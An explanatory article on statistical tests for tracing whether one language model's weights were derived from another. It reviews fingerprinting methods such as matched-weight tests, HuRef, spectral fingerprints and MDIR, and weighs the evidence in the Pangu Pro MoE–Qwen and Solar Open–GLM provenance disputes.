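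Llemma is the hardest case in the table. It descends from Llama 2 through CodeLlama, with 750 billion more tokens of training. Thakur and Khoury's similarity score had already fallen to 0.336 for CodeLlama, but the matching tests gave Llemma the same extreme result as a light fine-tune. The additional training had changed the weights considerably without erasing the order of the units.

The team also examined Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, as its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed. Against the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the matched-weights test again gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539. Miqu's p-value doesn't depend on these two comparisons, but they are a useful check that the test works properly at this size. Miqu and Llama 2 are related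 beyond reasonable doubt, and since Llama 2 was public before the leak, the natural reading is that Mistral built on Meta's model.

Zhu and colleagues also tested two unrelated models that were alike in every other respect. They trained both with the architecture of OLMo, an openly documented 7-billion-weight model, on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They ran the shuffling test, both matching tests and a fourth test, designed for models of different shapes, after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. None of the 16 results was close to those of the related pairs. The lowest was 0.027, from the fourth test at 18 billion tokens, but about one of 16 results from unrelated models should fall below 0.05 by chance.

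The experiment used one pair of models, and 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training. These limits matter little for the shuffling and matching tests, because their guarantee is proven for any length of training. The fourth test has no such proof, so a fully trained pair would have been more informative.

### Why similar predictions were no guide

Output divergence failed on CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2. CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the predictions of the original LLaMA or Amber did, though neither of those models descends from Llama 2. Any threshold loose enough to count CodeLlama as a relative of Llama 2 would also have counted the other two.

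This happens because unrelated models trained on similar web text come to make similar predictions, while CodeLlama's further training on code moved its predictions away from its parent's. The same convergence affects REEF, which compares models' internal activations. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured similarities of 0.61 to 0.80 among seven unrelated models.

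Shuffling doesn't work for comparing outputs, because a shuffled model gives exactly the same answers as the original. Every copy would have the same divergence from the suspect, so the ranking would be meaningless. Someone who can only query a model has to find real control models or use another source of randomness, such as the order of the source's training data.

### A second test for models of different shapes

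The matching tests don't apply when pruning or upcycling changes the number of layers or hidden units. For these cases, Zhu and colleagues designed a test that ignores the units' original order and compares two alignments with each other.

The test relies on the gated feed-forward layer, a design that most recent language models share. Each hidden unit computes two numbers from its input, the gate value and the up value. The layer adjusts the gate value, then multiplies it by the up value. The tester gives both models the same text and records both numbers for every unit. The matching algorithm then pairs the units of the two models twice, once by gate values and once by up values. If the suspect inherited a unit, both pairings should link it to the same unit in the source.

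With four units, the gate values might pair the source's units 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the suspect's units 3, 1, 4 and 2. If the up values give the same pairing, the alignments agree perfectly. Two random pairings would match one time in 24. The tester again scores the agreement with Spearman's correlation and combines the results across blocks with Fisher's method. If one model has fewer units, the tester pads it with zeros.

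The output looks like a p-value but has not been proven to be a valid one. Shuffling the source changes both pairings in the same way, so their agreement is unaffected, and the shuffling cannot show that such agreement is rare among unrelated models. For example, training might give two unrelated models a few units that respond strongly to punctuation, and both pairings would then link those units.

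This seems to be rare in practice. Across the 141 unrelated pairs, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while every related pair scored close to zero. These results support an error rate of a few per cent but not one in a million, because 141 pairs from only 21 models cannot rule out a true rate of 2%. A result of 10⁻⁶⁰ from this test means that the two alignments agree very closely, not that the chance of a false accusation is 10⁻⁶⁰.

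For older designs without gated layers, such as GPT-2, the tester trains a gated layer to imitate each model's original layer, then compares the imitations. A medical fine-tune of GPT-2 scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ against its parent. Three unrelated pairs scored between 0.36 and 0.77, which is encouraging, but three pairs are too few to establish an error rate.

### Finding the reused layers

The second test can also compare any block of one model with any block of another, which shows where reused weights ended up. Zhu and colleagues compared all 32 blocks of Llama 3.1-8B with all 28 blocks of its pruned descendant, Llama 3.2-3B, and counted a match when the result was below 0.0001. Every block of the smaller model matched exactly one block of the larger, in the same order. The four unmatched blocks were 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta had apparently removed every sixth block starting with the eleventh.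 If the results behave like p-values, 896 comparisons at that threshold should produce about 0.09 false matches, so 28 matches in the same order are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Meta had cut each layer from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192. Pairing individual units showed which ones it had kept, and they came from all over the original layer, not just the first part.

Heavier pruning made a model's blocks harder to match to its parent's. The team lists matches for 13 of the 16 blocks in Llama 3.2-1B. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, another pruned model, was easier to match. Its 16 blocks matched the first 15 blocks of its parent and the last one.

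Comparing every block with every other could also help trace upcycled models such as SOLAR-10.7B, which Bin Adil and Aamir's layer-by-layer tool missed, but the Stanford team did not test SOLAR.

A model can also be part copy and part original. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines layers taken from Mistral-7B with layers of a different kind. Zhu and colleagues applied the matched-weights test to separate components and got p-values of about 10⁻¹⁶ for the token embedding table and about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for one of the attention matrices in the first block. Two of the feed-forward matrices in the same block had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72, which give no evidence that they came from Mistral.

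In the Llama3-V dispute, a tester could have applied this kind of test to the resampler alone to avoid a match that came only from the shared Llama 3 ancestor.

A match in a single layer is weaker proof of copied weights than a match throughout the model, because the second test can also respond to a close imitation of a layer. The team replaced feed-forward layers of Vicuna 1.5, one at a time, with new layers that started from random numbers and learned to imitate the old ones. The test still linked all 32 replacements to Llama 2, with results between about 10⁻²⁶ and 10⁻⁶¹⁴. That is reassuring for a developer worried about evasion.

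### HuRef's weight products

*HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the closest earlier method, treated all of a model's weights as one vector and found that its direction hardly changes after pretraining. Ten descendants of LLaMA-7B had cosine similarities of at least 0.995 with their parent, while four unrelated models of the same size had similarities of no more than 0.016. When the researchers forced a model's weights away from its parent's direction during fine-tuning, its average benchmark score fell from about 63% to 40% by the time the similarity had dropped to 0.97.

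A direct comparison of weights fails if two files hold the same model in different arrangements. HuRef therefore compares products of weight matrices in which such differences cancel out. For each layer it computes three:

- X W<sub>Q</sub> W<sub>K</sub>ᵀ Xᵀ, from the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention one token pays to another.
- X W<sub>V</sub> W<sub>O</sub> Xᵀ, from the value and output matrices, which determine what information passes between them.
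- X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ, from the two matrices of the feed-forward layer.

X holds the embeddings, or numerical codes, of 4,096 rare tokens. Zeng and colleagues chose rare tokens because later training changes their embeddings least. Each product is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of numbers, and each entry in the first reflects how strongly one token would attend to another. The ten descendants scored between 0.91 and nearly 1 on these products, and the four unrelated models scored 0.03 or less. A neural network can then turn the products into a picture of a dog, which looks similar for related models. A developer can publish this picture as a fingerprint without revealing any weights.

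The gap between the two groups is wide, but HuRef does not provide p-values, as Zhu and colleagues point out, and it is hard to put an error rate on how alike two dog images look. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) later reported that HuRef identified the right base model for all 48 descendants of six models. This helps only partly, because the right model was always among the candidates. In a real dispute, the suspect model may descend from none of the candidates, and one of them will still rank first.

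*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) ran HuRef on a larger set of 27 unrelated pairs. All scored within 0.1 of zero except Llama 2 and DeepSeek's first 7-billion-weight model, which scored 0.38. That is far below the 0.996 or more for models with a shared base, but about 12 times the highest score among the four unrelated models in the original comparison. Testing only four controls therefore gives little information about rare coincidences.

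HuRef's score also depends on which tokens go into X. *SELF* (2025) shows that an accuser who chooses them can make two unrelated models look alike. Anyone using HuRef in a dispute should therefore fix the tokens by a public rule before looking at the suspect model. The Stanford matched-weights test doesn't have this weakness because it uses no input.

AWM, a successor to HuRef from several of the same researchers, aligns the two models' weights before comparing them. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports perfect scores on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs and describes the risk of false positives as near zero. However, finding no false positives in 90 unrelated pairs is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 3%.

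### The spectral fingerprints of 2026

The singular values of a weight matrix measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. They don't depend on the order of the hidden units, so a tester can compare two models without first matching up their hidden units. Two groups published fingerprints based on singular values in 2026, and they describe their errors differently.

Chen and colleagues measure each matrix's overall size as the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. They then correlate how this number changes across the layers of the two models. Models with a shared base scored at least 0.997. Unrelated models averaged 0.31. Models of different sizes from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.65, and one such pair reached 0.93.

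Those intermediate scores are useful for guessing which company made a model, but they make it harder to support an accusation that one model descends from another. Models from one series can share an architecture and a training recipe without sharing any weights, so part of the score reflects how a developer trains its models. A suspect model might score well above an ordinary unrelated model because its developer closely followed the source model's published recipe.

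One of the pairs may also be mislabelled. Chen and colleagues class Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture of experts, as two sizes in the same series. AWM gave them a similarity of 0.67, while no other pair in that group scored above 0.09. Mistral may well have upcycled the larger model from the smaller one, which would make the high score correct.

Chen and colleagues summarize their accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair from the closer group scores higher than one from the more distant group. The AUC was 0.85 for telling models in the same series from unrelated ones, and 1.00 for telling models with a shared base from those in the same series. It does not give the share of unrelated models that a tester would wrongly accuse at a chosen threshold.

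He, Chen and colleagues (2026) do report that share in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*. They measure how evenly the gate matrix in each layer stretches vectors in different directions. They then average the results within eight sections of the network, which reduces the model to eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their sets of numbers. With a threshold of 0.9, the test identified 27 of 30 related pairs (90%) and wrongly matched 4 of 90 unrelated pairs (4.44%).

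With four errors in 90 pairs, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%, even if the pairs were independent. The errors also show why a tester can't rely on the textbook p-value for a correlation. If the eight numbers were random, a squared correlation of 0.9 or more would occur about 3 times in 10,000. It occurred more than 100 times as often, probably because the numbers follow similar trends from the first layers to the last even in unrelated models.

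A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more descendants. At a 1% false positive rate, the method's power was 83% when He and colleagues used the 64 largest singular values of each matrix and 43% when they used 128. On a smaller set of 29 pairs, both settings had separated the related models from the unrelated ones perfectly.

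## Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B: a disputed accusation

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters that it had trained on its own Ascend chips. On July 4, a pseudonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub accusing Huawei of upcycling the model from Qwen2.5-14B, which Alibaba had released in September 2024. Huawei denied it the next day, so the accusation has to be judged on evidence from the weights.

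Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research division, denied the accusation. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab said it had trained the model from scratch and had not continued training someone else's. The claim mattered a great deal to Huawei because the company was trying to show that its Ascend chips could produce models as good as those trained on Nvidia's.

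HonestAGI also pointed to the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, according to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying* (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei's statement, quoted in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025), said that some basic components used code from other open-source models and that Huawei had marked the copyright as the licences require. This is enough to explain the notices, because a programmer who reuses licensed code honestly leaves such a line in place. As with Llama3-V, shared code does not prove shared weights.

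Both models also have 48 layers, 5,120 channels (the numbers that represent each token as it passes through the network), 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), says the company chose these dimensions by simulating many candidates on Ascend chips, with 40 to 64 layers and 4,096 to 8,192 channels. Upcycling would explain the match more simply, but so would borrowing a design that was known to work. OpenLLaMA and Baichuan, for example, both use the design of Meta's original LLaMA.

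### The standard-deviation fingerprint

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes HonestAGI's method. Every layer has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. For each matrix, the tester calculates the standard deviation of its weights, which measures how widely they are spread. A model with 48 layers therefore yields four sequences of 48 numbers. The tester rescales each sequence to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then correlates it with the corresponding sequence from the other model. If one model has fewer layers, the tester stretches its sequences by interpolation.

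Suppose the weights in four successive layers of one model have standard deviations of 0.020, 0.022, 0.026 and 0.028, and those in another model have standard deviations of 0.030, 0.033, 0.039 and 0.042. Each number in the second list is 1.5 times the corresponding number in the first, so the correlation between the lists is 1, even if the individual weights in the two models don't resemble each other.

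The fingerprint reduces the roughly 3 billion attention weights in each of these two models to 192 numbers. Randomly shuffling the weights inside every matrix would destroy a model but leave its fingerprint unchanged. The Stanford tests, by contrast, depend on which weights correspond to which.

Yoon and colleagues found correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, with a mean of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, and those within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

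They then tried the method on models with documented parents. The curves of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which Nvidia fine-tuned from Llama 3.1-70B, were almost identical to its parent's. Two reasoning models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B also kept its pattern. The most relevant check was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. Its curves were still very similar to its parent's.

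These checks show that descendants keep the pattern, but they do not measure how often unrelated models share it, which an accused company would want to know.

Yoon and colleagues also found similar curves in the feed-forward layers, but they give no correlations for them. For comparison in these layers, they used Qwen2-57B-A14B, a Qwen mixture-of-experts model whose curves differed from Qwen2.5-14B's. One such model gives little indication of what curves an unrelated model with Pangu's dimensions would have.

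### How much information 48 layers carry

The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it would be if the 48 points were independent. Neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other, so the sequences are smooth curves, and two smooth curves can easily rise and fall together for long stretches by chance. With independent points, the textbook formula gives unrelated sequences less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of reaching 0.927.

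Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent points that would carry the same information. For two sequences of length *n*, a common approximation is

n_eff = n × (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the lag-one autocorrelations, meaning how strongly each layer's value correlates with the next layer's in the same model. As an illustration, suppose that both are 0.9. Then r₁r₂ is 0.81, and 48 × 0.19 / 1.81 is about 5. The 48 layers would carry the information of five independent points.

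With five points, unrelated sequences would reach 0.927 about once in 85 tries. A match that close is still some evidence, but a tester who compared a new model with a few hundred others would expect several by chance. The 0.9 is assumed, and anyone with the two models could measure the real value. Yoon and colleagues say they calculated p-values but do not mention adjusting for neighbouring layers.

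The correction also assumes that the two curves have no common trend. If training usually gives later layers more widely spread weights, for example, the curves of unrelated models will rise together, and reducing the number of points doesn't solve that. The spectral test by He and colleagues probably had the same problem.

The correlations for the four kinds of matrix are weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be, because the query and key matrices of a layer are trained together and all four kinds may follow the same trend with depth.

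### How similar unrelated models can be

Control models avoid these theoretical problems if there are enough of them, but HonestAGI had few. The fourteen models that Yoon and colleagues list for their experiments are Pangu, OLMoE (an open mixture of experts), nine models from the Qwen family, and three from the Llama family, one of which is a fine-tune of another. So the comparison for Qwen2.5-14B uses unrelated models from essentially two lineages. Even if all ten of the other models in the twelve-model comparison had been independent and unrelated, the p-value could not have been lower than 1/11.

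In 2026 Chen and colleagues ran the same fingerprint on 27 unrelated pairs drawn from eight models. Five pairs scored at least as high as Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. However, Chen and colleagues label the scores in their charts as scaled from 0 to 1. If they converted the scores from ordinary correlations, which run from −1 to 1, the original values were lower. The table gives both readings.

| Pair | Relationship | Published score | Correlation, if rescaled |
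|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B | Unrelated | 0.956 | 0.912 |
| Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Unrelated | 0.952 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B | Same series, different sizes | 0.813 | 0.627 |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | Same series, different sizes | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| Lowest-scoring fine-tune and its parent | Descendant | 0.997 | 0.994 |

The rescaled reading is probably right, because none of the 27 published scores is below 0.48 and the rescaled scores fit HonestAGI's usual range of 0.3 to 0.7 better. On that reading, Pangu's 0.927 is only slightly above the highest score for an unrelated pair. It is well below the descendants' scores, although all of those models had much less further training than the 13 trillion tokens Huawei reports for Pangu.

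The two Llama 2 models are the hardest result for HonestAGI to explain. Meta trained them separately, at different sizes, and AWM, the test that aligns weights before comparing them, found a similarity of only 0.012. Yet their standard-deviation curves match better than those of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B on either reading. Models trained with the same recipe can evidently have nearly the same curves without sharing any weights. Nobody has shown that Huawei followed Alibaba's recipe, but a team that copied the dimensions of a successful model might well have copied its learning rates and starting scales too. zhangxinyue reported that some commenters on Chinese forums objected at the time that standard deviations were not enough to establish descent, and these results support their objection.

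The fingerprint is still useful. On LeaFBench, a public benchmark for such methods, it identified 99.2% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. Ordinary fine-tunes score so close to 1 that a strict threshold easily separates them from unrelated models. But heavily retrained descendants and models with similar recipes could both score around 0.927, and HonestAGI had too few examples of either to tell them apart.

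### MDIR and the embedding tables

A month after the accusation, Ruichong Zhang of Tsinghua University published a test that can distinguish shared weights from a shared recipe. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, or MDIR, usually starts with the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have different tokenizers but share 101,486 tokens, about two-thirds of Pangu's vocabulary. Both models represent each shared token with 5,120 numbers, one per channel.

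Two separately trained models may well arrange these tokens in similar ways, with "cat" near "dog" and far from "tax". But each model's arrangement lies along its own arbitrary axes, which are determined by its random starting weights. Further training changes a descendant's arrangement somewhat but largely preserves its axes. MDIR therefore compares the models' axes rather than their arrangements.

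It first finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best turns one embedding table into the other. This is the orthogonal part of the matrix E′ᵀE, where *E* and *E′* are the two tables restricted to their shared tokens. The result should be a random rotation that mixes every channel with every other if the models are unrelated. For a copy, it should be the identity, which leaves each channel in place, or a reordering of the channels if somebody had rearranged them.

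The second step uses a matching algorithm to find the reordering closest to that rotation, and measures how close it is with a number called the trace. A perfect match has a trace equal to the number of channels, here 5,120. A random rotation compared with one fixed reordering usually has a trace between about −2 and 2. Since the algorithm searches all possible reorderings and keeps the best, chance can produce a much higher trace, and the p-value allows for that:

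p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2)

Here *c* is the trace, *n* is the number of channels, and n! is the number of ways to reorder them. The formula leaves out a small correction. With 5,120 channels, the result is significant only if the trace exceeds about 280.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the trace was 3,862, or 75% of its maximum. This gives a p-value of about 10⁻³²²²³⁷³, and Zhang concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights. The p-value that MDIR gives for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and the model Alibaba upcycled it from implies a trace of about 63% of the maximum. By this measure, Pangu is closer to Qwen2.5-14B than an acknowledged upcycled model is to its parent.

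The exact p-value depends on an idealization. Zhang proves that the rotation is uniformly random when one of the tables still holds its random starting values, and argues that training preserves this if the optimizer treats all directions alike. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, does not quite meet this condition because it adjusts each coordinate separately. But it does treat all channels alike, so an argument like the Stanford team's would still limit how often unrelated models' channels could line up in their original order. The idealization affects how small the p-value is, but it could hardly account for a trace nearly fourteen times the significance threshold.

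### Checks on MDIR

Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, so if Huawei had started from Qwen's weights, it would have had to create embeddings for the tokens that Qwen lacked, and might have replaced all the others too. HonestAGI guessed that Huawei had filled the mismatched entries with random numbers. The question is whether the old axes would survive such a change.

The MDIR paper tests this on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The experiment discarded the model's embedding table, switched to an unrelated tokenizer and trained new embeddings from scratch, keeping the other weights as the starting point. After 1.6 billion tokens, MDIR found nothing significant. After 3.3 billion, it matched 828 of the 896 channels to their original positions, with a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, and by 4.8 billion it matched them all. The inherited layers use particular channels for particular information, so training leads the new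 embeddings to use the same channels.

Another experiment tested whether training data alone could cause a match. It used four small models, combining two sets of random starting weights with two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched even after training on different data, while those with different starting weights did not match even after training on the same data. MDIR counts models with the same starting weights as related, although neither descends from the other. Two companies' models could therefore match, in principle, because they started from the same random numbers. That is unlikely for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, because their vocabularies and feed-forward layers differ, and a random number generator would hardly have given matching values to the same tokens.

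MDIR can also compare individual layers, so it can handle some cases where other tools failed. It traced the 48 layers of SOLAR-10.7B to the first 24 and last 24 layers of Mistral-7B, as SOLAR's makers had documented. It also found a source layer in Llama 3.1-8B for each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2-1B, whereas Zhu and colleagues list matches for 13.

### Which model came first

Both tests, like most tests of descent, are symmetric. Swapping the models in MDIR only transposes the rotation matrix, which leaves the best trace unchanged. Strong similarity between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B is therefore consistent with Huawei building on Alibaba's model, Alibaba building on an unreleased Huawei model, or both building on a third model.

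Zhang used the release dates, about nine months apart, to decide which model descended from the other. That is reasonable, although a release date doesn't show when a model was trained. For Qwen2.5-14B to descend from Pangu, Alibaba would have needed access to Huawei's private weights before September 2024, and nobody has suggested that it had. A common ancestor is harder to rule out. For example, Huawei could have started from another model in the Qwen2.5-14B family, such as a fine-tuned version, and Pangu would still have matched Qwen2.5-14B.

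A third related model doesn't always show which of two models is the parent. Li and colleagues' rule identifies the parent by comparing the directions in which two other models lie. If a tester used Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen2.5-14B as the third model, the directions from Qwen2.5-14B to the chat version and to Pangu would be nearly unrelated, because each reflects a different training run. The rule would therefore identify Qwen as the parent whether Pangu was its child or its parent. A useful third model would have to branch off somewhere other than Qwen2.5-14B.

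### What the evidence supports

HonestAGI's published statistics did not justify the certainty of its accusation. Yoon and colleagues alleged "information fabrication" and said that the core contributors probably knew of their misconduct, but a correlation between weights cannot show what anybody knew. Huawei was right that reusing code with its copyright notices intact is ordinary practice, and critics of the method correctly objected that models trained with the same recipe can have similar curves.

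HonestAGI's central claim may still be correct. MDIR's result is much stronger evidence that the models share weights, and neither a common recipe nor reused code would explain it. Huawei's July 5 statement predates that analysis and so does not address it. The three news reports of the statement mention no training logs or early versions of the model that would support the claim of training from scratch.

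The MDIR result concerns the embedding tables, so it does not by itself show how much else Huawei might have reused. Applying the same steps to the attention matrices would help answer that. The 2026 revision of the MDIR paper, which Zhang wrote with Daniel Goldstein, more cautiously lists Pangu under "models of unclear origin" and says that the method is not meant for making direct accusations.

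Proof that Pangu Pro MoE descends from Qwen2.5-14B would not by itself establish a licence violation, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and distribute the result if they keep the required notices. Such proof would damage Huawei mainly by contradicting its claim that it trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch. Alibaba had not commented by July 7, according to zhangxinyue.

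Huawei could answer that question with checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Its technical report describes three phases of training: a first phase of 9.6 trillion tokens, a reasoning phase of 3 trillion, and a final phase of 0.4 trillion. If Huawei had started from Qwen2.5-14B, the earliest checkpoint would be closer to Qwen than the finished model is, which would show that the models are related and that Pangu came from Qwen. If it had started from random weights, the earliest checkpoint would share Pangu's channels but not Qwen's.

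## Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air: a similarity that did not show descent

Huawei responded to its accusers with a statement. When the South Korean startup Upstage faced a similar accusation in January 2026, it opened its training records the next day.

Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to develop large general-purpose models within South Korea. On December 30, 2025, it presented Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102.6 billion weights. On January 1, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another startup, Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, his evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of weights that rescale the numbers passing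 through the network.

Descent mattered more here than for Pangu because the project required teams to train their models from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reported that the science ministry wanted evidence of random starting weights and a traceable training run, and that any reuse of trained weights would disqualify a model. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reported that the ministry eliminated another team, Naver Cloud, on January 15 over the weights of an encoder.

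### Upstage's defence

About 70 people from industry and government came to Upstage's session in Seoul on January 2, and about 2,000 watched online, according to Digital Today. The company's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints and replied to Ko's claims one by one.

His best argument was that unrelated models normally have similar LayerNorm parameters. He compared Ko's finding to noticing that two English dictionaries have similar contents. Upstage had also repeated the comparison using Pearson correlation instead and found no match, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*.

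Kim's other statistical argument was weaker. Solar Open has 48 layers, each with two sets of 4,096 LayerNorm scales. That makes 393,216 numbers, or about 0.0004% of the model, and Kim concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. But Ko had not compared the rest, so his analysis could not show whether it was different. KoreaTechDesk added to the error by reporting that only 0.0004% of the weights matched. Even so small a fraction of the model can be enough to test for copying, since a few hundred thousand numbers are plenty for recognizing a copy if the tester compares them properly.

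The tokenizers differed too. Solar Open's has about 196,000 entries, of which about 80,000, or 41%, also appear in GLM's. Kim said that tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%. Measured against GLM's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000, the overlap is 53%. Upstage clearly hadn't copied the tokenizer. But a developer can give an existing model a new tokenizer, as the MDIR experiment did with Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the difference reveals little about the weights.

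By then Ko had deleted his original report and was instead claiming that the two models' token embeddings had nearly the same distribution because Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code. Kim replied that developers of major open models don't publish their training code. Even if Upstage had reused the code, that would not have proved that the models shared weights, just as shared code didn't prove it in the Pangu dispute.

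Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air have similar designs. In its *Solar Open Technical Report* (January 5, 2026), Upstage acknowledges that it kept its arrangement of experts close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b because those designs had already worked. Solar Open sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, plus one that every token uses.

Ko apologized on January 2 or 3, depending on the report. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* quotes him as accepting that similar layer values alone could hardly establish shared weights. He said he had published his analysis before cross-checking it because the model was a matter of national discussion.

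### Why unrelated LayerNorm scales look alike

Both models have 4,096 channels. Before each attention or feed-forward step, a normalization layer rescales a token's 4,096 numbers to a standard overall size, then multiplies each by its own learned scale. Ko compared these learned scales. Developers usually start them all at 1, and training tends to leave them positive and fairly close to one another.

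The cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in *a*. Suppose that two unrelated models each have *n* scales with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Since the lists are independent, the average product of two matching entries is about m², so the top of the fraction is about nm². The average square of an entry is m² + s², so the bottom is about n(m² + s²). The cosine is therefore about

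m² / (m² + s²) = 1 / (1 + (s/m)²)

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, this comes to 1/1.0324, or about 0.97, almost exactly what Ko reported. The 0.18 is only an illustration, but other plausible values lead to the same conclusion. A standard deviation of 0.10 gives 0.99, and 0.25 gives 0.94.

An example with four channels shows the effect. Suppose one model's scales are 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, and another's are 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The patterns are uncorrelated, since the models agree on two channels and disagree on the other two. But the products of the matching scales add up to 4.00, and the squares of each model's scales add up to 4.16, so the cosine is 4.00/4.16, or about 0.96.

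The Pearson correlation subtracts each list's mean before taking the cosine. The lists become 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2. Their products are 0.04, −0.04, −0.04 and 0.04, which add to zero. With 4,096 channels, the correlation between unrelated lists will differ from zero by chance, but usually by no more than about 0.03.

Most of a model's weights don't have this problem. The entries of attention and feed-forward matrices scatter on both sides of zero, so *m* is close to 0 and so is the expected cosine. That is why the same measure could separate a quantized copy of Mistral-7B from an unrelated model, but it hardly works on the kind of weight Ko compared.

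The shuffling method used by Zhu and colleagues would have exposed the mistake without comparing other models. Putting GLM's 4,096 scales in random order would have barely changed their cosine similarity with Solar Open's, because nearly all of that similarity came from the shared mean.

### Sionic AI's second analysis

Ko's company later published a correction, Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It adds two comparison models with the same 4,096 channels. INTELLECT-3 is a known descendant, which its developer fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air. Microsoft developed Phi-3.5-MoE independently. These are the results for the scales that come before each attention step:

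| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar Open has a higher cosine similarity to Microsoft's Phi than to GLM. By Ko's original reasoning, the case that Upstage copied Phi would therefore be stronger than the case that it copied GLM.

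The analysis also compares layers that don't correspond, such as layer 10 of Solar Open with layer 30 of GLM. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, matching layers should have been clearly more similar than the others. But the average cosine was 0.950 for matching layers and 0.940 for the others, and the average correlations were 0.013 and 0.011. The analysis reports cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 across the layers, yet a standard deviation of only 0.0012. These can't both be right, so the exact figures need some caution, though neither the range nor the standard deviation would support the accusation.

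Sionic AI also checked whether INTELLECT-3's scales matched GLM's only because its developer had frozen them during fine-tuning. A match between frozen scales would not show how well the pattern survives training. Training had changed more than 90% of the scales in the first three layers, and fewer than 10% from layer 13 on. The changes were tiny, averaging about 0.0005 even in the first layer.

This makes INTELLECT-3 a good example of light fine-tuning, which is what Ko had alleged, but it doesn't show how trillions of tokens of continued pretraining would change the scales. Solar Open's scales average 0.3 to 0.4 and GLM's about 1, so any training that turned one set into the other must have been drastic. A correlation near zero is therefore strong evidence against a light fine-tune but weaker evidence against a heavily retrained descendant. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm scales alone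 are not enough to settle the question, and recommended methods such as HuRef and REEF. MDIR would also suit this case, because the two models have the same number of channels and share about 80,000 tokens.

### Training records as evidence

A developer's records can provide direct evidence of how training began, unlike a comparison of finished models. Kim said Upstage had started from random weights and trained for three months, recording every stage in what he called a "parenting diary". According to KoreaTechDesk, the loss started high and fell gradually, while scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose steadily.

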